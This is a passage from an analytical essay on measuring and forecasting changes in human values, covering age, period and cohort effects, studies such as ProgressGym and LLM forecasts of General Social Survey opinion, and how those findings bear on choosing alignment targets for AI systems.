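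Two weeks is very little time for values to change, so most of this instability is probably noise, but there were signs that not all of it was. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and agreement between the models fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). If people's choices were only varying randomly around a fixed baseline, the gap would make no difference. Among the roughly half of participants who answered the repeated pairs more consistently, choices came to depend on fewer facts as the sessions went on. These participants may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

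Instability also made people harder to predict. When each person had their own model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. With a single language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. In three of four comparisons, however, errors for the least stable group also grew as more questions separated the test from the training data. Constant noise would not produce that growth, although increasing tiredness could.

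If changes last, a developer should give recent choices more weight, as does a training method that Keswani and colleagues cite. If people have settled dispositions, an early choice is as informative as a late one, so favoring recent choices discards good data and makes the system follow noise. A developer needs only three sessions to run Kiley and Vaisey's test before deciding how to weight the choices. Whether a lasting change should count in the alignment target is a separate, moral question.

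Views on issues other than kidney allocation also show this kind of instability. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, examined 544 questions from ten panels and concluded that long-run stability on average often hides a lot of short-term instability, although some people hold stable views on any given issue.

### After a conversation with a chatbot

People's answers can also shift because of what they were doing just before answering. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured the values of 200 American adults three times in a session that typically lasted 29 minutes. Each time, participants read a real person's dilemma, wrote advice and then rated how much they resembled the people in various short descriptions. Before writing the second piece of advice, three quarters of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which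 the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed text that language models had written about the same dilemma.

The conversations moved people's priorities toward personal interests, especially success and status, and away from social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with the group that only read a text. After everyone spent about six minutes on the third dilemma without AI, the difference had almost disappeared (−0.06 to +0.08 points).

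Between the second and third measurements, scores in the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the comparison group's score rose by 0.11. About a third of the narrowing between them therefore came from the comparison group, not from chatbot users returning to where they had started. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small lasting effect. The conversations also took longer than reading the text, so extra time spent thinking about the dilemma may have caused some of the shift.

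Other influences last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Rahman and colleagues also cite a 30-minute exercise designed to strengthen concern for others, whose effects were still detectable after four weeks.

A developer who asks about people's values right after they have used a chatbot may record a shift that disappears by the next task. If an earlier survey had asked the same questions without a chatbot, the difference between the two surveys would look like a period effect. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation or again after a delay.

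### From minutes to decades

We can't forecast long-term change by extrapolating from any of these short studies. A shift of 0.4 points in half an hour doesn't imply an enormous shift in a year, and a 20% rate of changed answers within two weeks doesn't mean nobody will hold the same views in a decade. The table below shows how much an average answer would move over different periods at the General Social Survey's typical rate of 0.34 points a year.

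| Time between first and last answers | Expected movement | What the answers can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | Less than 0.0001 points | How easily the setting shifts an answer | Whether repeated shifts add up |
| Two weeks | 0.01 points | How noisy people's judgements are | Almost everything about slow change |
| Four years | 1.4 points | Whether individual changes tend to last, and large shifts on prominent issues | Slow movement that everyone shares |
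| Twenty years | 6.8 points | How far people moved, and in which direction | Whether ageing or the times moved them |

Short studies are still useful to someone planning a long one, because they measure the noise. Suppose annotators judge the same cases twice in one session and agree with themselves 90% of the time. If they agree with their original answers at the same rate one and two years later, their individual judgements have probably not changed in any lasting way. If agreement falls to 87% and then 84%, some of the changes are lasting. Without the repeats in the first session, a developer could mistake the initial 10% of disagreement for a year's change in values. The developer should also compare the average judgements at each date, since a small overall shift is hard to detect from agreement rates when many annotators switch in both directions.

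Even a panel that runs for decades follows only the people who joined it, and most of these panels start with adults. Kiley and Vaisey call for more research on children and adolescents, whose values may still be forming, and so do Edelmann and colleagues. A panel of adults that began in 2026 could show how its members' values had changed by 2050, but it would include nobody born after 2008.

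## How alignment projects infer the direction of value change

Panels follow too few people for too short a time to show where a whole society's values are heading, so researchers have turned to other records. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on text from nine centuries and tested whether AI systems could keep up with changes in values. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) asked language models to predict American survey results. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023), written for social scientists rather than AI developers, trained a model on opinions labeled by date and used it to estimate answers for years when the survey hadn't asked the question.

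| | Qiu and colleagues | Ghenis | Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Books, legal documents and other text, 1221–2022 | National percentages from the General Social Survey, 1972–2024 | Answers from 68,846 people in the same survey, 1972–2021 |
| Comparison over time | Each century with later ones | Earlier survey years with 2024 | Years with and without a given question |
| Ages and birth years | Unused, though some library records give them for authors | In the survey, but not in the prompts | In the survey, but not in the training data |
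| Age, period and cohort effects | All change belongs to the date | All change belongs to the date | Mixed together in what the model learns about each person and year |

### A model for each century

Developers usually train AI systems on the preferences of people alive today. Qiu and colleagues worry that such systems will reinforce today's moral mistakes, a risk they call *value lock-in*. A system trained this way in 1750 might have defended slavery. The researchers want AI systems to learn how moral views change, which they call *progress alignment*.

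Testing this would require people from the past, so the researchers built substitutes called *human proxy models*. They sorted their texts by century, from the 13th to the 21st. For each century, they further trained two sizes of Meta's language model Llama 3 on that century's text. They then taught the resulting 18 models to answer questions, using about 3,000 modern examples that GPT-4 had judged free of values and of references to any particular time. To measure each model's values, they asked it 5,104 questions about morality and worldviews and converted the answers into scores on 19 dimensions.

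In the tests, an AI system moves forward one century at a time and learns from the current proxy's preferences. There are three tasks:

- *PG-Follow* rewards the system for matching the values of the current century.
- *PG-Predict* gives more weight to matching later centuries.
- *PG-Coevolve* lets the system influence the proxy, then measures how close the proxy comes to the values of later centuries.

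The last two tasks treat whatever came later as progress. If people's morals had become worse from one century to the next, a system would still score well for anticipating the decline.

The simplest method retrains the system on each century's preferences as they arrive, while other methods retrain it on forecasts. Suppose researchers record a preference for the first of two answers to a question as +1 and for the second as −1. If the 18th-century proxy scores −1 and the 19th-century proxy scores +1, a straight line through those points gives +3 for the 20th century. The program treats +3 as a strong preference and puts three copies of the question in the training data. The forecast uses only each century's preferences and their dates, so it would be the same whether people had changed their minds or new generations had replaced them.

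The scores below are for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Where the researchers ran two versions, the table gives the better score.

| Training target | PG-Follow (out of 8) | PG-Predict (out of 45) | PG-Coevolve (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current century | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Forecast one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
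| Forecast two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

The method that made no predictions did best on the prediction task. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score answers. With RLHF, the two-century forecast scored 29.5 and following the current century scored 23.3, both lower than any method in the table. Low scores don't always mean bad forecasts, because repeated training sometimes left models unable to answer questions, which counted as a score of zero. Qiu and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory.

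The results warrant caution for two further reasons. First, the paper gives incompatible definitions of the one-century forecast. Under its main equation, the forecast repeats the current century's preferences, so the first two rows of the table would differ only by chance. Under a theorem in its appendix, it continues a straight line. Second, the results don't include a system whose values never change. Such a system might score well, because the proxies' answers on some basic moral questions were similar in every century.

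### What a century-long step can show

If the texts represented everyone alive in each century, and their authors had the same mix of ages each time, the difference between two centuries would give p + c, like a row of the Lexis table. Ageing couldn't have caused that difference, so the data would show which direction society had moved. They still wouldn't show whether people had changed their minds, because few authors wrote in more than one century, leaving almost no cohort to follow from one to the next.

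ProgressGym's century-long steps hide shorter changes. In Gallup's polls, acceptance of same-sex relations rose by about 30 points after 2001 and then fell by nine, all within a single step. Nine centuries also provide only eight changes to learn from, and the most recent compares the 20th century with the 21st, which had barely begun.

Real collections of text don't represent everyone. Legal documents make up about 69% of the characters in Qiu and colleagues' data, calculated from the document counts and average lengths they report. They found that religious content peaked in the 16th century and fell sharply after the 17th, which they connect to the Reformation and the Enlightenment. But a shift from sermons to court documents in the later centuries would also reduce religious content, even if people's faith had stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that changes in the mix of sources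 could bias their results. Their automatic measure of religious content also worked badly for the 19th and 21st centuries, where it matched GPT-4's ratings less closely than giving every text the same rating would have.

Inferences from historical text also depend on who got to write it. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well language models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, and they warn that the written record is a biased sample of the past. They chose books at random from a large library collection. To widen the range of voices, they then added more women authors, a memoir by a man who had escaped or been freed from slavery, and works in English from publishers in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

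A change of author can look like a change of opinion. One of their questions is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. An 1882 report by the colonial government gave him much of the credit. In 1922, the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu gave that credit to Indians themselves. If a collection contained only the first text for the 1880s and only the second for the 1920s, opinion would seem to have reversed, even if British officials and Indian nationalists had disagreed all along.

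The date on a text can also mislead, because publishers reprint work by dead authors, whereas surveys question only living people. One sample from the ProgressGym data is dated 1831, but it is a shortened edition of a book by Lord Kames, who died in 1782, and it quotes Shakespeare. Kames was born in 1696, so calculating his age from the date on the text would make him about 135.

Qiu and colleagues sort their texts by publication date alone, but the library record for that sample also gives birth and death years for both Kames and his editor. Researchers could use such records to sort some texts by the author's birth year and, with more work, by date of writing. That would fill in part of a Lexis table for authors whose books survive.

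### Old text in a modern model

The proxy models also contain too much modern information. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text before the researchers trained it on historical text. They also used another modern model, Mistral-7B, to clean the historical texts, and instructed it to translate old or foreign language into modern English. Any modern ideas introduced in translation would make past centuries look more like the present.

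A published example suggests that the 13th-century model still reflects its modern training. When asked about the relation between God and the King, it replied that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be appointed by God. A medieval writer would probably not have described the king's authority as one belief among many. Qiu and colleagues report that the proxies are limited in how well they reflect historical trends in values, and they later trained a second set to try to improve on this.

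Several groups have since avoided the problem by training models from scratch on old text. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) describe Talkie, a model trained only on English text published before 1930. Its makers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages because these can insert present-day facts. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text from before 1913, then taught it to answer questions using only vocabulary from historical documents.

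Training on historical text does help. Underwood and colleagues tested whether models could pick out the original words or sentences missing from old passages. Talkie did so 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a version of the same size trained on web text. When models had to write their own answers, however, commercial models did better than the historical ones, and no model was fully convincing.

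Even a model with no modern knowledge would be weak evidence of what most people believed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. The researchers prompted a smaller and a larger model with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one invented population statistics that contradicted each other within three lines. These outputs show that the prejudice appeared in print, but not how many Poles shared it or whether younger Poles shared it less.

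Yakura and colleagues accept this limit and use Talkie to study people living today. They assigned 240 participants to interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict how that model would judge morally contested situations. People tend to believe that past societies were more moral than their own, and participants who had used Talkie held this belief less strongly afterward than those who had used GPT-5.5. The experiment also gives researchers a reason not to measure past values by asking people what they remember.

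### Forecasting the General Social Survey

Ghenis uses a survey that samples the whole American adult population, so the data are not limited to people who left writing behind. The preprint proposes treating alignment partly as a forecasting problem, in which developers use predictions of future values as one input when choosing an alignment target.

In the first test, a version of GPT-3.5 received survey results up to 2010 and predicted the results for 2024 on 16 questions. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. It usually underestimated how far opinion would move. For example, the share of Americans who thought abortion should be legal for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, but the model predicted 46%.

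By these figures, the model is about 1.4 times as accurate as a forecast of no change. The preprint's introduction puts its advantage over straight lines and other standard forecasting methods at 2.2 times, but the results for the 16 questions support only the smaller figure. The number of questions on which the model got the direction right is also inconsistent, at 15 in the text and 14 in the table. The model's training text ran until September 2021, so it may have included evidence of how opinion moved during most of the period the model was supposed to predict, as Ghenis acknowledges.

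The second test was stricter. GPT-4o's training ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. Its prompt gave these percentages of Americans who thought that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all":

| 1973 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 13% | 29% | 42% | 57% | 62% |

GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% chance that the result would be between 66% and 72%. The survey found 54.7%. A straight line through the 2010 and 2021 figures gives 67.5%, so the model did little more than continue the trend. Assuming no change since 2021 would have halved the error. GPT-4o also predicted that 73% would support legal marijuana, but the survey found 68.5%, again outside the model's stated range.

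GPT-4o couldn't determine from national averages why acceptance had been rising. Most of the increase between 2002 and 2018 happened within cohorts, and cohort replacement added only about half a percentage point a year. Starting from 62% in 2021, replacement alone would have brought acceptance to about 63.5% by 2024. A forecast of 69% could therefore be right only if adults kept changing their minds at close to the old pace. No one could have predicted the fall from this breakdown, but it would have been a good reason to give a much wider range.

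Ghenis broke the results down by age only after making the forecast:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 79% | 68% | 61% | 53% |
| 2024 | 69% | 61% | 51% | 45% |

Acceptance fell by 7 to 10 points in every age group. New cohorts can't explain this, because after three years most people in each group still came from the same cohorts. The cause must be a period effect, a change in how the survey reached people, or both. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups only narrowed from 26 points to 24, so someone with only the 2024 snapshot could still have concluded that acceptance was about to rise.

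The preprint's introduction describes missing this reversal as a critical failure of the method, but its discussion treats the fall as noise and recommends that alignment follow the long upward trend. Its conclusion leaves the question open, which is the most defensible position. Dismissing a fall as noise because it goes against the trend assumes that the trend will continue, which the forecast was supposed to test.

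GPT-4o's longer forecasts are equally confident. It predicted that acceptance would reach 66% in 2030 and 80% in 2100. The range for 2030 is 57% to 75%, so its lower end is above the level measured in 2024. For marijuana, the range for 2050 extends to 103%, which is impossible. Ghenis warns that these are not reliable projections.

### Income in place of age

Ghenis also asks what people would value if AI made everyone much richer. In the 2024 survey, 43% of people in the lowest quarter of incomes accepted same-sex relations, compared with 67% in the highest quarter. Ghenis takes this 24-point gap to indicate how far values could shift as wealth grows.

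The reasoning is the same as predicting that today's young people will come to think like today's old people, but with income in place of age. The survey didn't observe anyone becoming richer. People with high incomes may differ from others in education, age, religion and where they live, and giving everyone more money wouldn't necessarily change these. The gap may also depend on being richer than others, which can't be true of everyone.

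The preprint cites Inglehart's theory of postmaterialism in support, but that theory holds that security in childhood shapes people's values. If so, a rise in income would mostly affect the next cohort, and adults' present incomes would be a poor guide to that effect. A researcher could test the idea by comparing people who have similar incomes today but grew up in richer or poorer families. A panel study could also show whether adults' values change after their income rises, provided it compared them with people whose income stayed the same over those years.

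Ghenis argues in one passage that the income gap is more than a correlation, but writes in the list of limitations that the gap doesn't establish cause and that education or urban living might explain it. The other limitations listed are that the study was exploratory, covered only the United States and tested only questions on which opinion had shown some change, a selection that may make the models look better at forecasting than they are. Ghenis also stresses that predicting a value gives it no moral authority, and opposes using forecasts to override people's stated preferences without a democratic mandate.

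### Filling in the years a survey missed

Kim and Lee work with individual answers rather than averages. Most questions in the General Social Survey appear in only one or two years, so their model estimates how the people interviewed in a given year would have answered questions that weren't asked that year.

The model represents each question, respondent and survey year by a list of 50 numbers, called an *embedding*. A language model produces the numbers for each question from its wording. The numbers for respondents and years start random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts the known answers well. Respondents with similar patterns of answers end up with similar numbers. The model then combines the three lists to calculate the probability that a respondent would agree with a given statement in a given year.

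Kim and Lee left age and other demographic information out of the training data because it didn't noticeably improve the predictions, although they kept party and political ideology. A person's other answers, for example about religion or marijuana, already give the model clues about age and birth year, so adding that information might barely improve the predictions even if both matter for values.

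The researchers tested how much each embedding mattered by shuffling it. They measured accuracy as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen "agree" answer above a randomly chosen "disagree" answer, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the researchers shuffled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.857 |
| Questions | 0.509 |
| People | 0.720 |
| Years | 0.849 |

Shuffling the years made almost no difference, but this doesn't show that period effects are small, because each respondent took part in only one year. If an event changed everyone's answers in 2008, the model could record this in the embedding for 2008 or in the embeddings of all the people interviewed that year. Both would fit the data equally well, much as different points on the solution line do. The measure also covers thousands of questions with very different levels of agreement, so a shift of a few points from one year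 to the next would hardly affect it.

The model's estimates for missing years are often good. When the researchers hid a question's results for a whole year, the predicted national percentage was within 5 points of the real one 74% of the time. When they compared the model with other organizations' polls from years when the General Social Survey hadn't asked the question, the average error was 12.0 points. This is close to the average difference of 11.2 points between the General Social Survey and other polls that asked the same question in the same year. Errors of this size still matter for measuring change, because at the survey's typical rate of 0.34 points a year, a 12-point shift would take about 35 years.

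For same-sex marriage, the model had results from seven surveys between 2006 and 2018, all using the version of the question without "should". Kim and Lee used it to estimate opinion back to 1972. The estimates closely match 16 outside polls taken between 1992 and 2015, but there are no comparable polls to check them against for the previous two decades, when same-sex marriage was an unfamiliar idea to many people. The estimates for the 1970s depend on the assumption that the answers that went together with support for same-sex marriage in the 2000s would also have done so then, apart from any adjustment the model learned for each year.

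The researchers also report on "forecasting", but in a limited sense. In those tests, the hidden year came after all the years for which the model had training data on that question, but the training data still included answers to other questions from the hidden year. A developer who wanted to predict what Americans will think in 2040 would have no answers from 2040.

The method could still help with an age-period-cohort analysis. The survey records respondents' ages, so a researcher could add them back after making the predictions and fill in empty cells of a Lexis table. But even a full table would give only the sums a + p and p + c. The researcher would need to mark the filled cells as estimates, because a smooth trend across them might come from the model rather than from the public. Kim and Lee found that the model underestimates disagreement within demographic groups and is less accurate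 for racial minorities and people with lower incomes or less education.

### What newer work measures

Later projects have made models better at reproducing opinions without separating the causes of change. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained models to predict how particular groups of Americans answer survey questions, and reports that the models also did well on survey rounds that weren't in the training data. If such a model learns how 18-to-29-year-olds answered in one year and then predicts how that age group will answer ten years later, the two groups will consist of almost entirely different people. The prediction will be right only if cohort and period effects are small or cancel out.

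*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models' answers with surveys from several dates. For the countries that models represented best, the answers were closest to the most recent survey round. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer World Values Survey questions. When the prompt gave no year, the models' answers best matched surveys from an average of 4.5 to 7 years before each country's latest one. Naming the year of the latest survey did almost nothing to correct this.

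The models also understated past changes in values and missed most reversals. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical estimate captured only 45% to 68% of the change, depending on the model. In six other countries, values had moved one way and then turned back, and the four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. A developer who asks a language model where values are heading is therefore likely to get an answer that is several years out of date and misses changes of direction, as GPT-4o's forecast did. The study compares national averages, so it can't show whether the models misjudge young people, old people or both.

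As of December 2026, no alignment study appears to separate age, period and cohort effects or to report a range of possible values for them. Keswani and colleagues come closest to testing whether individuals' changes last, but their sessions took place within about two weeks. The General Social Survey records age in every round, so researchers on the survey-based projects could already split each trend into cohort replacement and within-cohort change, give both parts to a forecasting model and test whether its predictions improve.

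## Forecasting values and choosing a target when the effects stay mixed

Separating a trend into age, period and cohort effects improves a forecast only if at least one of those effects is going to depart from its past pattern. If they all continue as before, an analyst can extend the overall trend without knowing its causes. A developer therefore has to settle what the alignment target is, and how long it must stay valid, before deciding whether the three effects matter.

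### When every explanation gives the same forecast

In the invented tolerance table, people of any given age score 0.5 points higher each year. If that continues and the mix of ages stays the same, the average will rise by 10 points in twenty years. If there is no age effect, 4 of those points come from the period effect and 6 from the cohort effect. If there is no period effect, all 10 come from the cohort effect, and if there is no cohort effect, all 10 come from the period effect. The total is the same in each case because p + c is the same everywhere on the solution line. The three forecasts also match if the population ages. If the average age rose by four years over the two decades, each would be a rise of 8.8 points.

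Fosse and Winship credit this result to the statistician Theodore Holford. They also make the broader claim that the identification problem does not affect forecasts, but this holds only if the forecast extends the straight-line trends. Kuang, Nielsen and Nielsen, in *Forecasting with the age-period-cohort model and the extended chain-ladder model*, work out which forecasting methods avoid the problem. An analyst can always add a straight line to the period effect and adjust the age and cohort effects to compensate. The forecast stays the same only if the method carries that added line into the future. Extending the period effect along its trend does this, as does starting from its latest value and adding the average past yearly change for each future year. Holding the period effect at its latest value or returning it to its past average does not.

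These choices can change the forecast even when they look like minor software settings. In the tolerance table, the period effect's average from 1990 to 2020 equals its 2005 level. If a program returned the period effect to that level, it would predict a rise of 3 points by 2040 under the story with no age effect, a rise of 10 with no period effect, and a fall of 7.5 with no cohort effect. Checking the fit to past surveys would not reveal the problem.

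By the same mathematics, it is safer to describe a slowdown as a change in the period trend's slope than to say the trend will stop. Suppose a developer expects the period trend to weaken by 0.2 points a year. Scores at each age will then rise by 0.3 points a year instead of 0.5, which gives a 6-point rise over twenty years under all three stories, whatever the true slopes are. The effect of the trend stopping would depend on how steep it had been.

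According to Kuang and colleagues, a line fitted through all the past data works well if nothing fundamental changes, whereas methods based on recent changes tend to forecast better after a sudden break. For example, Gallup's figure for acceptance of same-sex relations fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023. A line through every poll since 2001 would probably have predicted an immediate recovery, while a method that started from 64% would not have.

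### When one trend stops

Trends in values sometimes stop, for example when a law passes, a war ends or a campaign runs out of people to persuade. The table shows how much the average tolerance score would change between 2020 and 2040 in four cases, with the mix of ages held constant.

| After 2020 | No age effect | No period effect | No cohort effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trends continue | +10 | +10 | +10 |
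| The period trend stops | +6 | +10 | 0 |
| The period trend reverses | +2 | +10 | −10 |
| New cohorts stop differing | +7.75 | +6.25 | +10 |

If the period trend stops, only later birth years can raise the average, so it rises by 20 × c, which is 6, 10 or 0 points depending on the story. Under the story with no period effect, the forecast does not change, because there was no period trend to stop.

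The last row assumes that everyone born after 2000 resembles people born in 2000. The average still rises for decades because people born earlier are replaced only gradually. The table below assumes no age effect and shows how far each age group's cohort effect is below that of people born in 2000.

| Age | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
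| 40 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | −9 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| Average | −4.5 | −2.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

Replacement adds 2.25 points in the first decade, 1.5 in the second, 0.75 in the third and nothing after that. It ends this soon because the invented population contains nobody over 59. In a population where people live into their eighties and nineties, it would take more than sixty years. The gap in voting between American women and men persisted in the same way after its cause had ended. A woman who was 21 when women gained the vote in 1920 was only 53 in 1952, when the election data Smith describes begin.

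Smith also doubts that it is often useful to imagine separate linear period and cohort trends continuing indefinitely. This gives forecasters a reason to take the lower rows of the first table at least as seriously as the top row.

### A forecast about European identity

The direction of one real forecast depended on whether it assumed an age effect or a cohort effect. Since 1996, the Eurobarometer surveys have asked people in the European Union whether they see themselves only as nationals of their country or also as European. In 2004, 58% of adults in the 15 countries that had been members since 1995 said they saw themselves as at least partly European, and older people were less likely to say so. Lutz (2012) points out in *Demographic Metabolism* that the ageing of Europe's population will reduce this share if people become more national in outlook as they age, but that the share will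 rise if each cohort keeps the identity it formed when young.

Lutz and his colleagues estimated that being born a year later raised the share of adults with a partly European identity by 0.48 percentage points. Assuming that this would continue and that cohorts would keep their identities, they forecast that 226 million adults, or about 68%, would have a partly European identity in 2030 and 104 million would have only a national one.

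Age alone cannot explain the survey results, because Europeans of a given age differ from one survey to the next. But repeated surveys do not separate the effect of birth year from the effect of the survey date, so Lutz goes too far in arguing that age profiles from several dates allow researchers to tell age effects from cohort effects. The forecast therefore also depends on the assumption that period effects have no trend.

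Striessnig and Lutz (2016) returned to the subject in *Demographic Strengthening of European Identity*, during the refugee crisis and just before Britain's referendum on leaving the EU. European identity had risen most in Germany, Austria, Sweden, Finland and Greece since the earlier study, but had fallen in Britain and France. Generational replacement was under way in all seven countries, so it alone is unlikely to explain such different changes.

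In a statement from his university, WU Vienna, Lutz said the new results showed that predictions for specific cohorts were much more robust than the trend his team had extrapolated to younger ones. The difference matters in any long forecast. *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models* separates future results for cohorts already in the data, which require forecasting only the period effect, from results for later cohorts, which also require forecasting the cohort effect. In the tolerance table for 2040, researchers have already surveyed the cohorts aged 40 and 50 but not those aged 20 and 30, so half of the population's score depends on a guess about people who were children or unborn in 2020. Inglehart's forecast about postmaterialism had the same problem when the cohorts born after 1965 did not continue the trend.

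### Which target needs which slope

The table below gives the expected change over twenty years for five possible targets. Where there are three figures, the first is the change if there is no age effect, the second if there is no period effect, and the third if there is no cohort effect.

| What the system should match | What the developer needs to know | Change over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
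| The population's present average | No slope | None to forecast |
| The population's average in 2040, if all trends continue | p + c | +10 |
| The population's average in 2040, if the period trend stops | c | +6, +10 or 0 |
| Today's adults as they will be in 2040, if all trends continue | a + p | +4 |
| Today's adults with twenty more years of experience, but in today's climate of opinion | a | 0, +4 or −6 |

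A repeated survey gives p + c and a + p, so the second and fourth targets can be used without separating age, period and cohort effects, as long as the trends continue. The two targets suit different systems. A system that advises a government should keep up with the population, including people who have yet to reach adulthood, while a personal assistant that stays with the same users for twenty years should keep up with those users. In the example, the government's system would have to move 10 points and the personal assistant only 4.

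Some people would like AI systems to follow the values we would hold if we had lived longer and seen more. This target, in the last row, is the hardest because even the direction of the adjustment is unknown in the example. The age slope could be 0, 0.2 or −0.3 points a year, so a developer who tried to make a system "wiser" in this sense might make it more tolerant, make it less tolerant or leave its tolerance unchanged.

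Bounding the age slope would narrow the range, but age is a poor measure of experience. Growing older also changes people's health, their income and what they stand to lose. An age effect on tolerance could combine better judgement with less willingness to reconsider, just as an age effect on vocabulary combines learning with cognitive decline. A developer interested in experience would do better to study it directly, for example by asking people of the same age about assisted dying and comparing the answers of those who have cared for a dying relative with the answers of those who have not.

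### Should every kind of change count?

Even if we knew the slopes, we would still have to decide whether a system should follow them. *Axiological Futurism* distinguishes how human values are likely to change from how they should change. Danaher, who wrote it, thinks people have reason to study the first whatever they believe about the second. Those who suspect that present morality is mistaken may want to anticipate later values, as some American judges have tried to do in order to be on the right side of history. Others are confident in present morality and need warning of changes they would want to resist.

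The main argument for targeting present values is that they have authority. The people a system affects hold these values now and can object if the developer gets them wrong, and a new survey can check the result. The obvious objection is value lock-in, since the system would also preserve the majority's moral mistakes. Present values also include whatever mood prevails during the survey, so they are less stable than they seem.

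Forecast values make more sense as a target for decisions that are hard to reverse. If a system will shape a constitution or a fifty-year infrastructure plan, most of the people it affects may not be adults yet, and ignoring their probable views would favor today's adults. But a forecast that people will hold a view is no evidence that the view is right. A reliable forecast that people will become crueler would be a reason to prepare for that change, not to make the system crueler now.

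Any steady trend that leads to our own values looks like progress when we judge it by those values, so apparent improvement in the past is a weak reason to expect more. In the tolerance table, 20-year-olds scored 50 in 1990 and 65 in 2020. Someone in 2020 who shares their values and considers 65 the right score will see thirty years of improvement. If the trend continues at the same pace, 20-year-olds will score 75 in 2040, which is 10 points worse by the same standard.

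This doesn't make all moral progress an illusion. The abolition of slavery greatly benefited people who had been treated terribly, and we can recognize that without measuring how similar past values were to ours. Other changes are harder to judge. Many people in earlier centuries would be appalled at how little time we spend with our second cousins, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong. Even judging a change by who benefits requires a moral judgement that survey trends can't provide, because slaveholders lost something they valued and we have to decide that their loss should not count.

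A third approach is to follow *reflective values*, the ones people would hold after thinking carefully with good information. Keswani and colleagues want systems to follow legitimate changes in moral judgement and ignore those caused by tiredness, bias or lapses of attention. They argue that a system that misses legitimate changes will lose its users' trust. The distinction is hard to apply to the participants in their kidney experiment who came to rely on fewer facts. If they were tired, the system should learn from their earlier choices, when they were weighing everything, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should learn from the later ones.

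Other participants kept using many facts and changing their answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may not have formed a settled view, in which case a developer should show them more cases and wait. Or they may prefer to consider each case in detail, in which case the system could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies. Both explanations fit the same choices, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

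Classifying a change in values as an age, period or cohort effect doesn't establish whether the change is legitimate. A period effect might come from a moral panic or from a public inquiry that exposed real abuses. A later cohort might be more tolerant because of better education or because of propaganda in schools. Giving period effects less weight because they are "passing" would discount what people learned from the inquiry as well as the panic.

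The difference between replacement and within-cohort change matters morally in one respect. People who change their minds have held both views, so the change is some evidence, though often weak, about which view survives reconsideration. When younger generations replace older ones, the population's values can shift without anyone changing their mind. Replacement should count fully in a target that represents the population, since new adults have as much right to be heard as the people they replace, but it should count for much less as evidence that the new view is better.

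An average can hide this kind of conflict. If half of a population scores 30 and the other half scores 90, the average is 60, but a system set at 60 represents almost nobody. Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, argues that research on future values should focus on disagreement and on comparing different systems of value. For alignment, that is a good reason to report the spread of views at each age as well as the average.

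### When the system moves the values it follows

A forecast of values can change what people do. Danaher gives the example of a prediction that society will abandon privacy. People who like the idea can use the prediction to argue for new laws, while people who dislike it can organize to prevent them, so the prediction may bring about its own success or failure. He thinks this problem affects all study of the future but is not a reason to give it up. He also describes a loop in which ideas lead to new technologies, which change what people can do and therefore what they value. An AI system built on a forecast would make that loop more direct, because it could express the forecast values to its users every day.

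Suppose tolerance would rise by 0.5 points a year without AI, and that each year users move 5% of the way from their own views toward those their AI system expresses. Both figures are invented. The effect then depends on the target:

- If the developer freezes the system at the 2020 average, it holds the public back. Tolerance rises by 6.4 points in twenty years instead of 10, and it can never get more than 10 points beyond the frozen target.
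- If the system matches the average each year, the average keeps its normal pace, but everyone moves toward the middle. Unless something else renews them, the differences between people shrink to 36% of their original size in twenty years.
- If the developer sets the system ten years ahead by extending the latest yearly change, the first forecast is 5 points above the public. This pulls the public up by an extra 0.25 points, so the next forecast is 7.5 points ahead. The yearly rise approaches a full point, twice its natural pace, and the developer may take this as proof that the forecast was right.

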